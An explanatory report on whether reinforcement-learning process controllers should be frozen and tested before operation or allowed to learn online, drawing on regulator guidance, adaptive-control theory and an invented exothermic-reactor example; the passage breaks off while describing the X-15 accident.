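# Testing reinforcement-learning controllers before operation versus learning online in safety-critical plants

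## How a reinforcement-learning controller works and when it can learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Engineers use it to make controllers, the software that reads a plant's instruments and moves its valves, heaters or pumps. A conventional controller follows a formula that an engineer chose and tuned, while a reinforcement-learning controller follows a rule learned through extensive trial and error. Few reinforcement-learning controllers run real plants so far. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to strict safety and stability requirements in fields such as chemical processing and power generation.

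A controller can finish learning by trial and error before it takes charge of the plant, or it can keep learning during operation. The difference matters a great deal to whoever has to approve the controller, because a test result applies only to the control rule that was tested. If further learning changes that rule, the result no longer describes the one running the plant.

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A vessel holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and coolant carries the heat away. A learned controller sets the coolant valve once a minute, making 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift and 1,440 in a day. If the coolant removes too little heat, the contents warm up and the reaction speeds up, which releases more heat, so the temperature can run away. A high-temperature trip, a protection system independent of the controller, stops the feed when the temperature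 passes a limit. Durkin and colleagues simulated a closely similar system, a polymer reactor with target temperatures of 350 and 355 kelvin that runs away at about 365 kelvin.

### State, action, reward and policy

The state is the condition of the plant at a given moment. In the vessel, it consists of the temperature and the concentrations of the reacting substances. A controller rarely receives the full state. In the simulated polymer reactor, the program gets noisy readings of the temperature and two concentrations, but none of the initiator and the radicals, the substances that start the reaction and keep it going. Designers can make up for some of the missing information by including earlier readings. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) give their controller the current temperatures and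 the two previous sets, from which it can infer how fast the temperature is changing.

The action is what the controller does, here setting a valve's position. The state and the action together determine how likely each possible next state is. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy reactor in which high coolant flow lowers the temperature 90% of the time and leaves it unchanged the other 10%.

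After each action, a formula written by the designers computes a number called the reward. Durkin and colleagues give points for closing the gap to the target, a bonus for staying near it and a penalty of 1,000 points for a runaway. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions. Their policy is a neural network with two layers of 256 units and roughly 70,000 adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers.

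Training searches for the policy π with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ₊₁ ], for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes, including any randomness in the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bloor and colleagues write the objective as a cost to minimise, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

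The effect of a discount factor depends on the time between decisions. Durkin and colleagues use a factor of 0.9 with a decision every half hour, so a reward five hours (ten decisions) away counts for 35% as much as an immediate one. In the vessel, which has a decision every minute, the same factor would reduce the weight of a reward an hour away to 0.2%, and training would put almost no weight on a slow build-up of heat. With a factor of 0.99, the reward an hour away would count for 55%.

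Safety is one more term in this sum. Montana and colleagues trained a controller to switch heaters in a simulated submarine cooling loop. Its reward is the number of heaters switched on, minus a constant whenever the temperature reaches the limit. A policy can score well on such a sum and still cross the limit occasionally. Suppose that each trip subtracts 1,000 points from the score of the vessel's policy and that running hotter adds one extra point a minute. The hotter policy gains 1,440 points over a day, so without discounting it scores higher even if it causes a trip every day. Designers can raise the penalty or put a ceiling on the expected total of violations. Bloor and colleagues note that such a ceiling still permits individual violations, since it limits only the average.

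### One pass through the training loop

Montana and colleagues use a common algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimisation, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the discounted sum of rewards still to come from a given state. Applied to a simulated version of the vessel, the loop would go like this:

1. The program fills both networks with random numbers.
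2. At each simulated minute the actor receives the measurements and returns a probability for each possible valve setting. The program draws one setting at random, according to those probabilities, and applies it.
3. The simulator works out the vessel's next state, the reward formula scores it, and the program stores the measurements, the action and the reward.
4. After a fixed number of minutes the program adjusts the critic so that its estimates fit the rewards that actually came in. It then shifts the actor towards the actions that did better than the critic had predicted. The algorithm limits how far the policy can move in one update.
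5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the total reward stops rising, or until it reaches a preset number of rounds.

The random draw in step 2 is called exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The program learns only about actions it has tried. If it always opened the valve to 40% at a certain temperature, it would never collect evidence on whether 35% holds the temperature just as well with less coolant, and the policy would settle on whatever it happened to do early. Some trials are bound to go badly, and in a real vessel those would cause overheating.

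Training also takes very many steps. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated small reactor over 2 million one-second steps. The controller performed best after 1.2 million steps and got worse with further training. At one decision a minute, 1.2 million decisions would take the vessel more than two years of continuous operation. Tunkle and colleagues also ended a training run and started a new one whenever the power strayed from its target by more than 5% of full power, which they could do without consequence because the reactor was simulated.

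The simulator has to be fast, though. *Reinforcement Learning for Performance Optimization*, a 2023 set of Argonne National Laboratory slides by Dave, Sun and colleagues, reports that a detailed nuclear plant code needed about 16 hours to compute 1,000 seconds of operation, so the team used a faster, approximate model. Tunkle and colleagues gave up spatial detail for speed. Such simplifications can widen the simulator gap, the difference between how the simulated and real plants respond to the same actions.

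After training, the actor alone can serve as the controller. Engineers can also remove the random draw so that the controller always picks the most probable action. When Montana and colleagues did this, the number of heaters switched on varied less from step to step.

### Four arrangements for learning

Engineers can train a controller in a simulator using the loop above, then save the network and install it without the update step. This produces a frozen controller, whose policy no longer changes in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls this "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI". The best-known industrial case followed this route at first. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa describes a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Yokogawa built a model of the plant and trained its algorithm on it. Next,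 operators typed the program's proposed valve settings into the control system by hand. The program then controlled two valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. By March 2023 the field test had lasted almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes the same order of work in Saudi Arabia, with simulator training followed by a stepwise rollout. Both accounts come from the vendor, the Saudi one through the trade press, and they are better evidence of the companies' procedure than of how well the controllers worked.

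A frozen policy needs very little computing power on site. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes that calling the policy optimal assumes that the training environment is identical to the one in which the controller will run.

The program can also learn from the plant's logs of what operators or older controllers did and what followed, after which engineers freeze the result. Durkin and colleagues prefer this approach because accurate dynamic simulators are expensive and slow, and most processes have none. But the logs contain only the actions somebody took, so training can overestimate the value of actions nobody tried. Durkin and colleagues tested the approach on simulated records from 100 runs of 100 hours for each of three operating scenarios, under conventional controllers with randomly varied tuning. Tunkle and colleagues cite a real application,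 a system trained on operating history and installed in four coal-fired power stations. "Offline reinforcement learning" means learning from fixed records, but Montana and colleagues use "off-line" for training in a simulator.

Engineers can also retrain in batches and release each result as a new version. The installed policy stays fixed while they collect data and train its successor, then they replace it on a chosen date. ENEOS Materials put a new version into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Its staff have since been building another and say they can immediately return to the current version if the new one does not work.

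Finally, the controller can update its policy on the plant as it runs, which is called online learning. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard form, in which the program adjusts its policy after each new state and reward, before choosing the next action. In the vessel, that could mean 1,440 policies a day. Starting with a randomly initialized policy would be unwise, so the method in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) first trains the controller away from the plant, guided by a conventional controller, and then adapts it to the real process.

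The line between releasing a new policy and learning online is not always sharp. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for the acidity of an open algae pond that first learned to imitate a conventional controller and was then fine-tuned every day on the real pond. This counts as a daily release if someone examines each day's policy before it takes over; otherwise it is slow online learning.

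### What "adaptive" refers to

Writers usually call reinforcement learning adaptive. This is true of the training method, which adjusts the policy in response to results, but it need not be true of the controller in operation. Yokogawa calls the ENEOS model "self-learning", yet the learning it describes took place on the simulator. The company also reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, while its later account describes a new version starting up after the shutdown. The two statements are not easy to reconcile, but neither describes a policy that changed itself while it ran the column.

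A frozen controller can still look adaptive. In one of their simulations, Montana and colleagues cut the capacity of a heat exchanger partway through, and the trained controller switched off more heaters. It responded differently because the temperatures had changed, while its network stayed the same. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a program for tuning conventional controllers that trained only on simulated processes and adjusts to a new process using a network with a memory of recent measurements. If the network's numbers don't change, this is also a frozen controller, but anyone testing it has to vary the recent history as well as the present readings. The question for a supplier is which numbers in the installed software can change while the plant is running, and what changes them.

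### Where the controller sits in a plant

Process plants stack their controls in layers. At the bottom, simple feedback loops hold individual temperatures, levels and flows at their targets, which engineers call setpoints. Most of these loops use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control:

u(t) = Kₚ e(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(τ) dτ + K_d de(t)/dt

The error e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, u is the control action, and the three gains K are tuned constants. A PID loop on the vessel would open the coolant valve according to how far the temperature is above its setpoint, how much error has built up over time and how fast the error is growing. PID is hard to beat on every test. In the simulated reactor of Tunkle and colleagues, the learned controller had an average error of 0.15% of full power on a 200-second test, against 0.37% for PID. On a 20,000-second test, a hundred times the length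 of the power profile used in training, the learned controller's average error was 0.26%, against 0.0064% for PID.

Model-predictive control (MPC) does more computation at each step than a frozen learned policy, which did nearly all of its optimising before the plant ran. MPC uses an explicit model of the process to predict the effects of different series of future actions, picks the series that scores best within stated limits, applies the first action, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Durkin and colleagues cite a polyethylene producer that cut the time for switching between products by 25–50% with MPC and real-time optimisation.

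Supervisory control sets the targets for the layers below it and moves no valves itself. It often chooses these targets on economic grounds, such as demand or the price of energy. For well-understood processes, Bloor and colleagues think reinforcement learning belongs at this level, with proven controllers underneath to keep the process stable. The Argonne slides show the same arrangement for a nuclear plant, with a learned supervisor above PID and on/off controllers. The supervisor is rewarded for meeting power demand and penalised for breaking operating limits.

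The ENEOS column is an exception because the plant's existing automation had never managed those two valves, so operators had been setting them by hand. The invented vessel's policy also sets its coolant valve directly, with no PID loop to limit the effect of a bad decision.

The trip is separate from all these layers. Staff at the ENEOS plant said they weren't worried because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could stop the program and return to normal control. At Fadhili, the existing safety functions also stayed in place. In the vessel, the policy cannot change the trip or its limit, but it does affect how often the temperature reaches that limit. Engineers call each such event a demand on the trip. A trip that works nearly every time gives a plant much less protection if it is needed every week than if it is needed once in ten years.

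## What safety rules ask for before start-up, and why

Whoever decides whether the vessel's controller may start has to judge how often it will drive the temperature to the trip's limit, and has to do so before it has run the vessel at all. A rough calculation puts figures on how much the trip can make up for:

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × probability of failure on demand

The last term is the chance that the trip fails when it is needed. If that chance is 1 in 100, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years when the trip is needed once every ten years, but about once every two years when it is needed once a week.

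In nuclear power and aviation, the company that wants to use a system must show that it is safe, and much of that work comes before operation. There are several reasons for this, and some support testing in general more than they support freezing the policy.

### Why proof comes first

A runaway in a simulator does no harm, but the first one in the vessel could be the accident everyone wanted to prevent, and any lesson from it would come only after the harm was done.

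The trip makes this argument much weaker, because if it works, the first bad mistake causes only a shutdown and some lost product. But the calculation above holds only if the trip can handle every demand, and a learned policy may produce unusual ones. If the policy overcools the vessel for an hour, the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up. When the temperature does rise, stopping the feed no longer stops the heat, because the material that keeps the reaction going is already in the vessel. The engineers who chose the trip's limit may not have planned for this buildup.

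This reasoning implies that evidence should exist before a policy acts, and with online learning a new policy acts after every update. The reasoning also applies to a frozen controller that nobody tested properly, so it isn't in itself an argument for freezing.

Companies often present this evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that a plant or system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers a specific vessel, set of instruments, trip limit and version of the control software. If the controller is frozen, an inspector can check that the numbers in the installed network match those in the tested one, but with online learning the two could differ within a minute.

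A safety case could instead cover the learning process, meaning the update formula, the data it may use and the limits on how far it may change the policy. This approach is legitimate, but the company would have to prove much more, because it would have to show that every policy the process might produce is acceptable, including any learned from a faulty thermometer's readings.

A plant keeps changing after its controller's policy is frozen, as deposits build up in the cooling jacket and suppliers change the raw material. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes two such problems. "Data drift" means that the original data no longer represent operating conditions, and "model drift" means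 that the model no longer represents the process faithfully. Both can make an old test of a frozen controller misleading, and supporters of online learning can fairly argue that an updating controller might cope better with a fouled jacket. But engineers can check a frozen controller by comparing today's plant with the plant in the tests, whereas with an updating controller they must also track changes in the policy.

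CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and readily notice when it misbehaves. A neural network has no such logic to memorise, so the vessel's operators would have to rely on their experience of how the controller usually acts. If the policy keeps changing, that experience goes out of date, and an operator who sees the valve do something new can't tell whether the cause is a fault or an update.

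Someone must also be responsible for the design. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that aviation regulation relies on designers taking responsibility for what they design, and that software is not accountable. The agency distinguishes learned AI from learning AI by whether the designer directly controls the algorithm. If the vessel's controller learned online for six months and then caused a runaway, the supplier could blame the plant's data, and the plant's owner could blame the supplier's algorithm.

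Contracts or laws could settle in advance who is responsible, and the FAA allows for the law to place the responsibility elsewhere. Accountability is therefore mainly a reason to name a responsible party and keep good records. It also gives some support to freezing the policy, because a designer who must sign for a policy has good reason to examine it first, and can't do that if the policy will be learned during operation.

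The most direct argument for freezing the controller is that evidence about an old version may not hold for a new one. A single number in the network can affect many valve settings, so an update that improves the response to cold feed may alter the response to hot feed. More training can also make a controller worse, as it did in Tunkle and colleagues' simulated microreactor. Test results for the trip still hold after an update, and so does any comparison of the simulator with the plant. It is less clear how much retesting a small change needs. The FAA wants assurance methods that are sufficient for a revision and proportionate to it, but has not yet specified them.

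### Nuclear power

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC published their joint paper in September 2024 as a set of principles, which they state is neither a requirement nor guidance. Any future rules will go through each agency's usual procedure. If one of the three accepts an AI system, the other two need not accept a similar one. Nuclear operators must still demonstrate that they adequately control the risks of their activities, with or without AI. The joint paper is useful mainly because it indicates how the regulators who will read that demonstration think.

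The three regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter for safety or security and by how far the system acts without a person. This gives four regions. Applied to the vessel, they might look like this:

| | A person decides, with the program's help | The program acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one: a program suggests ways to save coolant, and an operator decides whether to use them | Region two: the policy sets the valve within a range in which no setting is dangerous |
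| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three: a program helps an engineer choose the trip's temperature limit | Region four: the policy sets the valve over its full range |

In region three there is time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it, and the regulators call for a robust process for doing so because an unnoticed error could do serious harm. In region four there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to deal with its failures. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as their example of a region-four use. They do not say how to quantify the risk in any region.

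An operator can't sensibly review 480 valve decisions in a shift, so the vessel's controller belongs on the autonomous side. Its vertical position is debatable. Someone who counts the trip's protection first could call the effect of a failure small and choose region two, but someone who first considers what a bad policy could do unchecked would choose region four and treat the trip as the more robust equipment.

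An example in the joint paper supports the cautious reading. An AI system analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbines to identify maintenance the plant could skip. This could affect reactor safety, though the two seem barely related, because less maintenance could mean more turbine shutdowns, some of which would also shut down the reactor and place undue demand on its safety systems. A coolant policy could place undue demand on the vessel's trip far more directly.

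When an AI system moves from region one to region two, the regulators expect its owner to keep its performance from degrading and to follow a change-control and notification process set in advance. A new frozen version every few months would fit such a process easily, but a policy that changes every minute probably would not, unless the process covered the learning procedure and its limits.

In the joint paper, the regulators warn that earlier confirmation of AI systems' performance "can quickly become obsolete", because many of these systems are designed to change their behaviour in response to feedback. This applies directly to online learning and much less to a frozen policy in a plant that stays the same. However, the regulators do not recommend freezing or rule out systems that adapt.

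The regulators' doubts about testing apply to frozen controllers too. As a system becomes more complex, its internal states multiply and adequate testing gets harder. For most AI systems, the regulators consider it impossible to gain significant assurance of safety from testing alone. Suppose, for example, that the vessel's policy receives the temperature and two concentrations, each with its two previous values, and that testers divide each of these nine inputs into 100 bands. Trying all 10¹⁸ combinations would take about 32,000 years at a million tests a second.

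Testers don't need to try every possible combination of readings. Most could never occur in the vessel, and the policy will usually respond in much the same way to similar readings. But a sample of tests can miss an isolated region where it responds quite differently. The regulators object to relying on tests alone, but they still list testing among the things that commonly provide confidence in a system.

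They also state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. For the vessel, engineers would then have a well-founded failure probability for the trip but none for the policy. If they assumed the worst case of a demand every day, a trip that fails 1 time in 100 would allow three or four accidents a year. Trouble-free running can put an upper bound on the rate of demands, but a low bound takes a long time to establish. The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the controller ran, so it is narrower than what the regulators are asking for.

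Their main suggestion is to get the confidence from the rest of the plant. Conventional equipment can restrict what the AI can do, and independent layers of protection can ensure that safety never depends on a single layer. If the conventional equipment allows only safe outputs, an unexpected failure of the AI may cause no harm. This works well when someone can specify in advance which outputs are safe. That is difficult for the vessel, because a valve position that suits a cool vessel could be disastrous in a hot one.

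The regulators also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and they note that AI may not be appropriate. The vessel's owner would therefore need to explain why a PID loop isn't good enough. Engineers understand PID loops well, and in Tunkle and colleagues' long test the PID controller was far more accurate than the learned one.

How much proof is enough depends on what could go wrong. In some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify, while in others the benefit may clearly outweigh the risk. The regulators give the example of AI taking over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling dangerous materials. The risk of damaging the enclosure may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

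### Aviation as a comparison

Aviation regulators distinguish more explicitly between frozen and learning systems. The FAA roadmap is a plan for developing ways to assure safety and does not set conditions for approval. The binding rules are the existing airworthiness regulations, which require designers to show that a system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptably small. An aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can carry AI.

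For learned AI, most of the assurance happens at the design stage, when the developer has to consider the whole range of conditions the system will meet during its life. Once the agency accepts the system, the developer monitors it in service and may record data to train an improved version. Each new version also goes through safety assurance, which limits how often the developer can release one.

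The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, but its detailed guidance on how to comply with them may not be, because it depends on tracing each part of a design back to a requirement. In the vessel, a conventional design might start from the requirement that the temperature stay below a limit. An engineer would derive a second requirement, that the valve open by a certain amount when the temperature rises at a certain rate, and a programmer would write the code that does this. A reviewer could trace the links between the requirements and the code in either direction.

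Training breaks that chain because nobody derives the numbers in the network from the top requirement, even though the designer can state it, and no single number has a purpose that a reviewer could check. The usual failure analysis also becomes harder, since engineers may be unable to identify how the network can fail. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing of the AI component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft, may address these problems. The FAA is more hopeful about testing than the nuclear regulators are, but it also expects to need new assurance methods and mentions formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

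For learning AI, the FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version. Assurance would have to address the learning itself, either as part of the learning process or through the system's operating environment. The agency worries that a system might learn something inaccurate, or something true only of unusual circumstances, and gradually lose the safety it had at the start. It treats such systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

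This caution applies only partly to a chemical plant. A trip can protect a vessel by stopping its feed, but an aircraft in flight has no close equivalent because it has to keep flying. The problem of qualifying a policy that does not exist yet is the same for both.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced much more detailed material, but until this year it did not cover reinforcement learning. In March 2024 the agency published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives that applicants can already use, although EASA does not regard the paper as definitive guidance. The paper introduces "learning assurance", planned and systematic work to show that errors in a learning process have been found and corrected, and that the result performs well enough on unseen data.

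Issue 02 mainly covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known correct answers. It also sets some objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers. For both, developers keep independent data sets for training, validation and the final test. Reinforcement learning does not fit this scheme neatly because the program creates its own data by acting. A new policy could therefore take the vessel to temperatures that a fixed test set does not contain.

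EASA also classifies AI by its authority. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems can choose and carry out actions, while a person keeps full oversight and can override them at any time. Level 3 systems act under remote monitoring or with no one involved. A coolant controller with an attentive operator would be roughly Level 2, and one that runs unattended for hours would be closer to Level 3. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so the unattended controller would fall outside it for a second reason.

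The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is leading EASA to turn this material into formal rules. In November 2025 the agency published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and reinforcement learning will follow. This gap is to be expected, because the agency's outline of the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02.

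A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include it in the recent work it listed for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for specific domains.

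In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the scope to include reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. The agency took comments until 12 August and was still calling the document a proposed issue in its September conference paper. An applicant can use it to see where European thinking is going, but cannot yet treat it as settled.

### Bans, burdens of proof and silence

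Neither the FAA nor the three nuclear regulators prohibit online learning. The FAA describes learning AI as a research topic, so an applicant has no agreed way to prove such a system safe. This may stop a project as effectively as a ban would, but an applicant who finds a convincing way to prove safety could still succeed.

The rules come closest to a ban for the most critical functions. Aviation engineers assign software and hardware an assurance level from A to E according to how bad a failure could be, with A and B for the worst cases. In Issue 02, EASA states that it will at first accept supervised learning only in applications that keep it out of levels A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning only at level D. The agency plans to revisit these limits as experience grows. They also apply to fixed systems, so an applicant could not avoid them by freezing the network.

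The same paper calls for strict version control, so that only tested and approved models go into service. This appears in a description of development practices that some applicants could choose to adopt, so it is better evidence of what EASA considers good practice than of a requirement, which would seem to rule out online learning.

The burden of proof comes mostly from older, more general law. Whatever technology they use, a nuclear operator has to show that it adequately controls its risks, and an aircraft designer has to show that a system does its job. Many engineering standards don't cover AI, so applicants who use it still have to prove safety but have less guidance on how. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that existing nuclear standards and guidance were written without AI in mind. They think agreed nuclear standards for AI are unlikely in the near future, and they recommend starting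 from the existing ones.

One standard they list, IEC 61508, covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems that have a safety role. It is not specific to nuclear plants, and its nuclear counterpart is IEC 61513. The vessel's trip clearly has a safety role. The coolant controller also has one if the owner's safety argument depends on it to keep demands on the trip rare.

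For cases that no standard covers, the three regulators describe a gap analysis. Their example is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. The plant's owner would look for the standards that come closest, such as those for control rooms and software, find the parts that do not work for AI, and decide how to deal with the remaining risk. For the vessel, the work could go like this:

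1. The owner lists what a conventional coolant controller and trip would have to satisfy.
2. Engineers mark the items that still apply unchanged. The trip's requirements should all be among them, provided that the policy cannot alter the trip and cannot create a demand that the trip was not built for.
3. They mark the items that a neural network cannot meet. Any requirement to trace each part of the software to a stated purpose would be one.
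4. For each of these gaps they choose other evidence, such as simulated faults, or conventional equipment that limits the harm.
5. They record which version of the policy the evidence covers, and what would make it out of date.

For a frozen controller, the fifth step produces one network file and a list of plant conditions to watch. If the controller learns online, the owner also has to account for the update program and the measurements it learns from. The evidence in the fourth step then has to cover policies nobody has seen, so safety depends much more on the equipment that limits harm.

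## Choosing whether the controller may learn on the live plant

Online learning makes the safety argument much harder, so the vessel's owner should propose it only if it offers a benefit that can't be achieved more easily another way.

### How a frozen controller becomes wrong

Fouling, a new feed or an ageing catalyst can make a frozen policy out of date. Suppose the vessel's policy opens the valve to 40% at the target of 350 kelvin, which balanced the heat of the reaction when the jacket was clean. After a year of fouling, that opening removes less heat, so the temperature rises until the policy opens the valve far enough to restore the balance, perhaps at 353 kelvin. The vessel then keeps running 3 kelvin closer to the trip. Online updates could correct this by making the policy open the valve further at 350 kelvin.

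A PID loop could also compensate for fouling, because its integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains. A designer can give a frozen policy the same ability by including the accumulated error among its inputs. In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park did this for a simulated small nuclear reactor and then compressed the trained policy into 18 numbers. In the test, heat transfer in the simulated plant was 8–10% worse than in the model. When the power demand ramped down and up, the learned controller had about half the accumulated error of a conventional one, but its worst momentary error was twice as large (10.7% against 5.0%). This is one simulation with modest changes, but it suggests that a policy can tolerate some fouling without learning in operation.

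Montana and colleagues mention another option: training several controllers in a simulator, each for a different fault. This works for faults that somebody anticipated, so the case for online learning is strongest when a fault is unforeseen, for instance if a contaminant in the feed changes the reaction. But nobody will have tested how the learning program responds to that contaminant either.

### Controlling well and learning well

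When a plant's behavior isn't fully known, its controller has to use the same actions to steer the plant and to learn how it responds. These aims conflict because steering well usually means small, smooth movements, which provide very little information about the plant's response. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in the early 1960s and called it dual control.

Suppose that one extra percentage point of valve opening lowers the vessel's temperature by 0.05 kelvin over the next minute, and that the temperature also fluctuates at random by about 0.2 kelvin a minute. If the program moves the valve up and down by d points for n minutes, the standard error of its estimate of the valve's effect is roughly

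0.2 / (d√n) kelvin per point

After an hour, the error is 0.026 (half the size of the effect) with one-point movements and 0.005 with five-point movements. The one-point movements would need 25 hours to reach the same accuracy, but the five-point movements disturb the temperature five times as much.

In principle there is an optimal compromise. Let x be the state of the plant and β the controller's belief, a probability for each way the plant might respond. The lowest achievable expected cost V then satisfies

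V(x, β) = min over u of E[ c(x, u) + V(x′, β′) ]

where u is the action, c its immediate cost, and x′ and β′ the state and belief one step later. An informative action improves β′ and so reduces later costs, which means that the controller experiments exactly when the information is worth the disturbance. Computing V for every possible belief is impractical except in very small problems.

Designers therefore use shortcuts. The simplest is to update a model of the plant at every step and act as if the latest version were correct. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* that such a controller may get stuck on the wrong model. They consider that methods that act on the most favourable plausible model require far too much computation. Methods that pick a plausible model at random can drive the plant further and further away from its intended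 state in the early stages.

A little algebra shows how a controller's own actions can mislead it. Let x be the vessel's temperature above target and u the extra valve opening in points, with

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ − b uₜ

Suppose the true values are a = 1.05 and b = 0.05, so that without extra cooling a deviation grows by 5% a minute. The present controller always sets u = 5x, which gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.80 xₜ. A model with a = 0.90 and b = 0.02 also gives 0.80, so as long as u equals 5x, no amount of data can distinguish the two. In the wrong model, the vessel cools down by itself, so a program trying to save coolant could reasonably set u to zero. A deviation of 0.5 kelvin in the real vessel would then grow to 9 kelvin within an hour. New data would reveal the mistake only while the vessel was heating up.

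*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) states that a model identified from a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. An adaptive algorithm that relies on the model may therefore recommend a controller change that makes the plant unstable.

### Quiet running and sudden oscillation

Control theorists call the missing ingredient persistent excitation. Write the records as pairs φₜ = (xₜ, uₜ). The condition requires a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time s,

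Σ φₜφₜᵀ ≥ α I, summed from t = s to s + N − 1

where I is the identity matrix. In every window, in other words, the records must vary by some minimum amount in every combination of temperature and valve position. If u is always 5x, the combination u − 5x never varies at all, and the condition fails.

A good adaptive controller holds the temperature steady, which tends to remove the excitation, or variation, that its estimates depend on. The records then contain little except noise, which slowly pushes the estimates of a and b away from their true values. Since the program recalculates the controller from those estimates, the controller drifts too, until the loop becomes unstable and the temperature starts to swing. The swings restore the missing excitation, the estimates recover, and the temperature settles again. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*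 (1985) showed that several widely known estimation algorithms can behave this way. Weeks of steady temperatures are therefore poor evidence that an updating controller is sound. Engineers would also have to track its estimates, and perhaps move the valve occasionally to keep them accurate.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure exactly. But every real plant also has fast responses that the designer leaves out of the model. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) studied how these affect adaptive controllers in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

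Model-reference adaptive controllers compare the plant's output with that of a reference model of the desired behaviour. In the simplest version, an adjustable gain k changes at a rate proportional to w(t)e(t), where e is the gap between the two outputs and w is a signal from the control loop. If a disturbance adds an oscillation of the same frequency to both signals, w contains c sin ωt and e contains a sin(ωt + φ). The product of these terms averages ½ac cos φ, which is usually not zero, so the gain drifts steadily in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

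Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant with the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer's model contained only the first factor, a simple response with a time constant of one second. With a constant target of 2.0 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but a gain was drifting and the loop eventually became unstable. The same happened with a target of zero and a constant disturbance, after a long period of apparently settled output. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance quadruples the time, so a short test with small disturbances could easily miss the problem.

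They concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. Anderson later described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and discussed it alongside remedies for such failures. Standard remedies include stopping updates while the error is small enough to be noise and keeping the gains within fixed bounds. Even so, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) called the slow form of this instability a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

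The instability results and remedies are for controllers with a few adjustable gains and don't apply directly to a network with 70,000 parameters. But a reinforcement-learning program could plausibly drift in a similar way if it kept updating in response to an error it can't remove, such as one caused by a daily swing in cooling-water temperature too large for the valve to cancel.

### The X-15 accident

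The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. His plane was the only one of the three X-15s with the Honeywell MH-96, an adaptive controller that did not use reinforcement learning. The MH-96 raised its gains until the control signal began to oscillate at around half a hertz, then lowered them.

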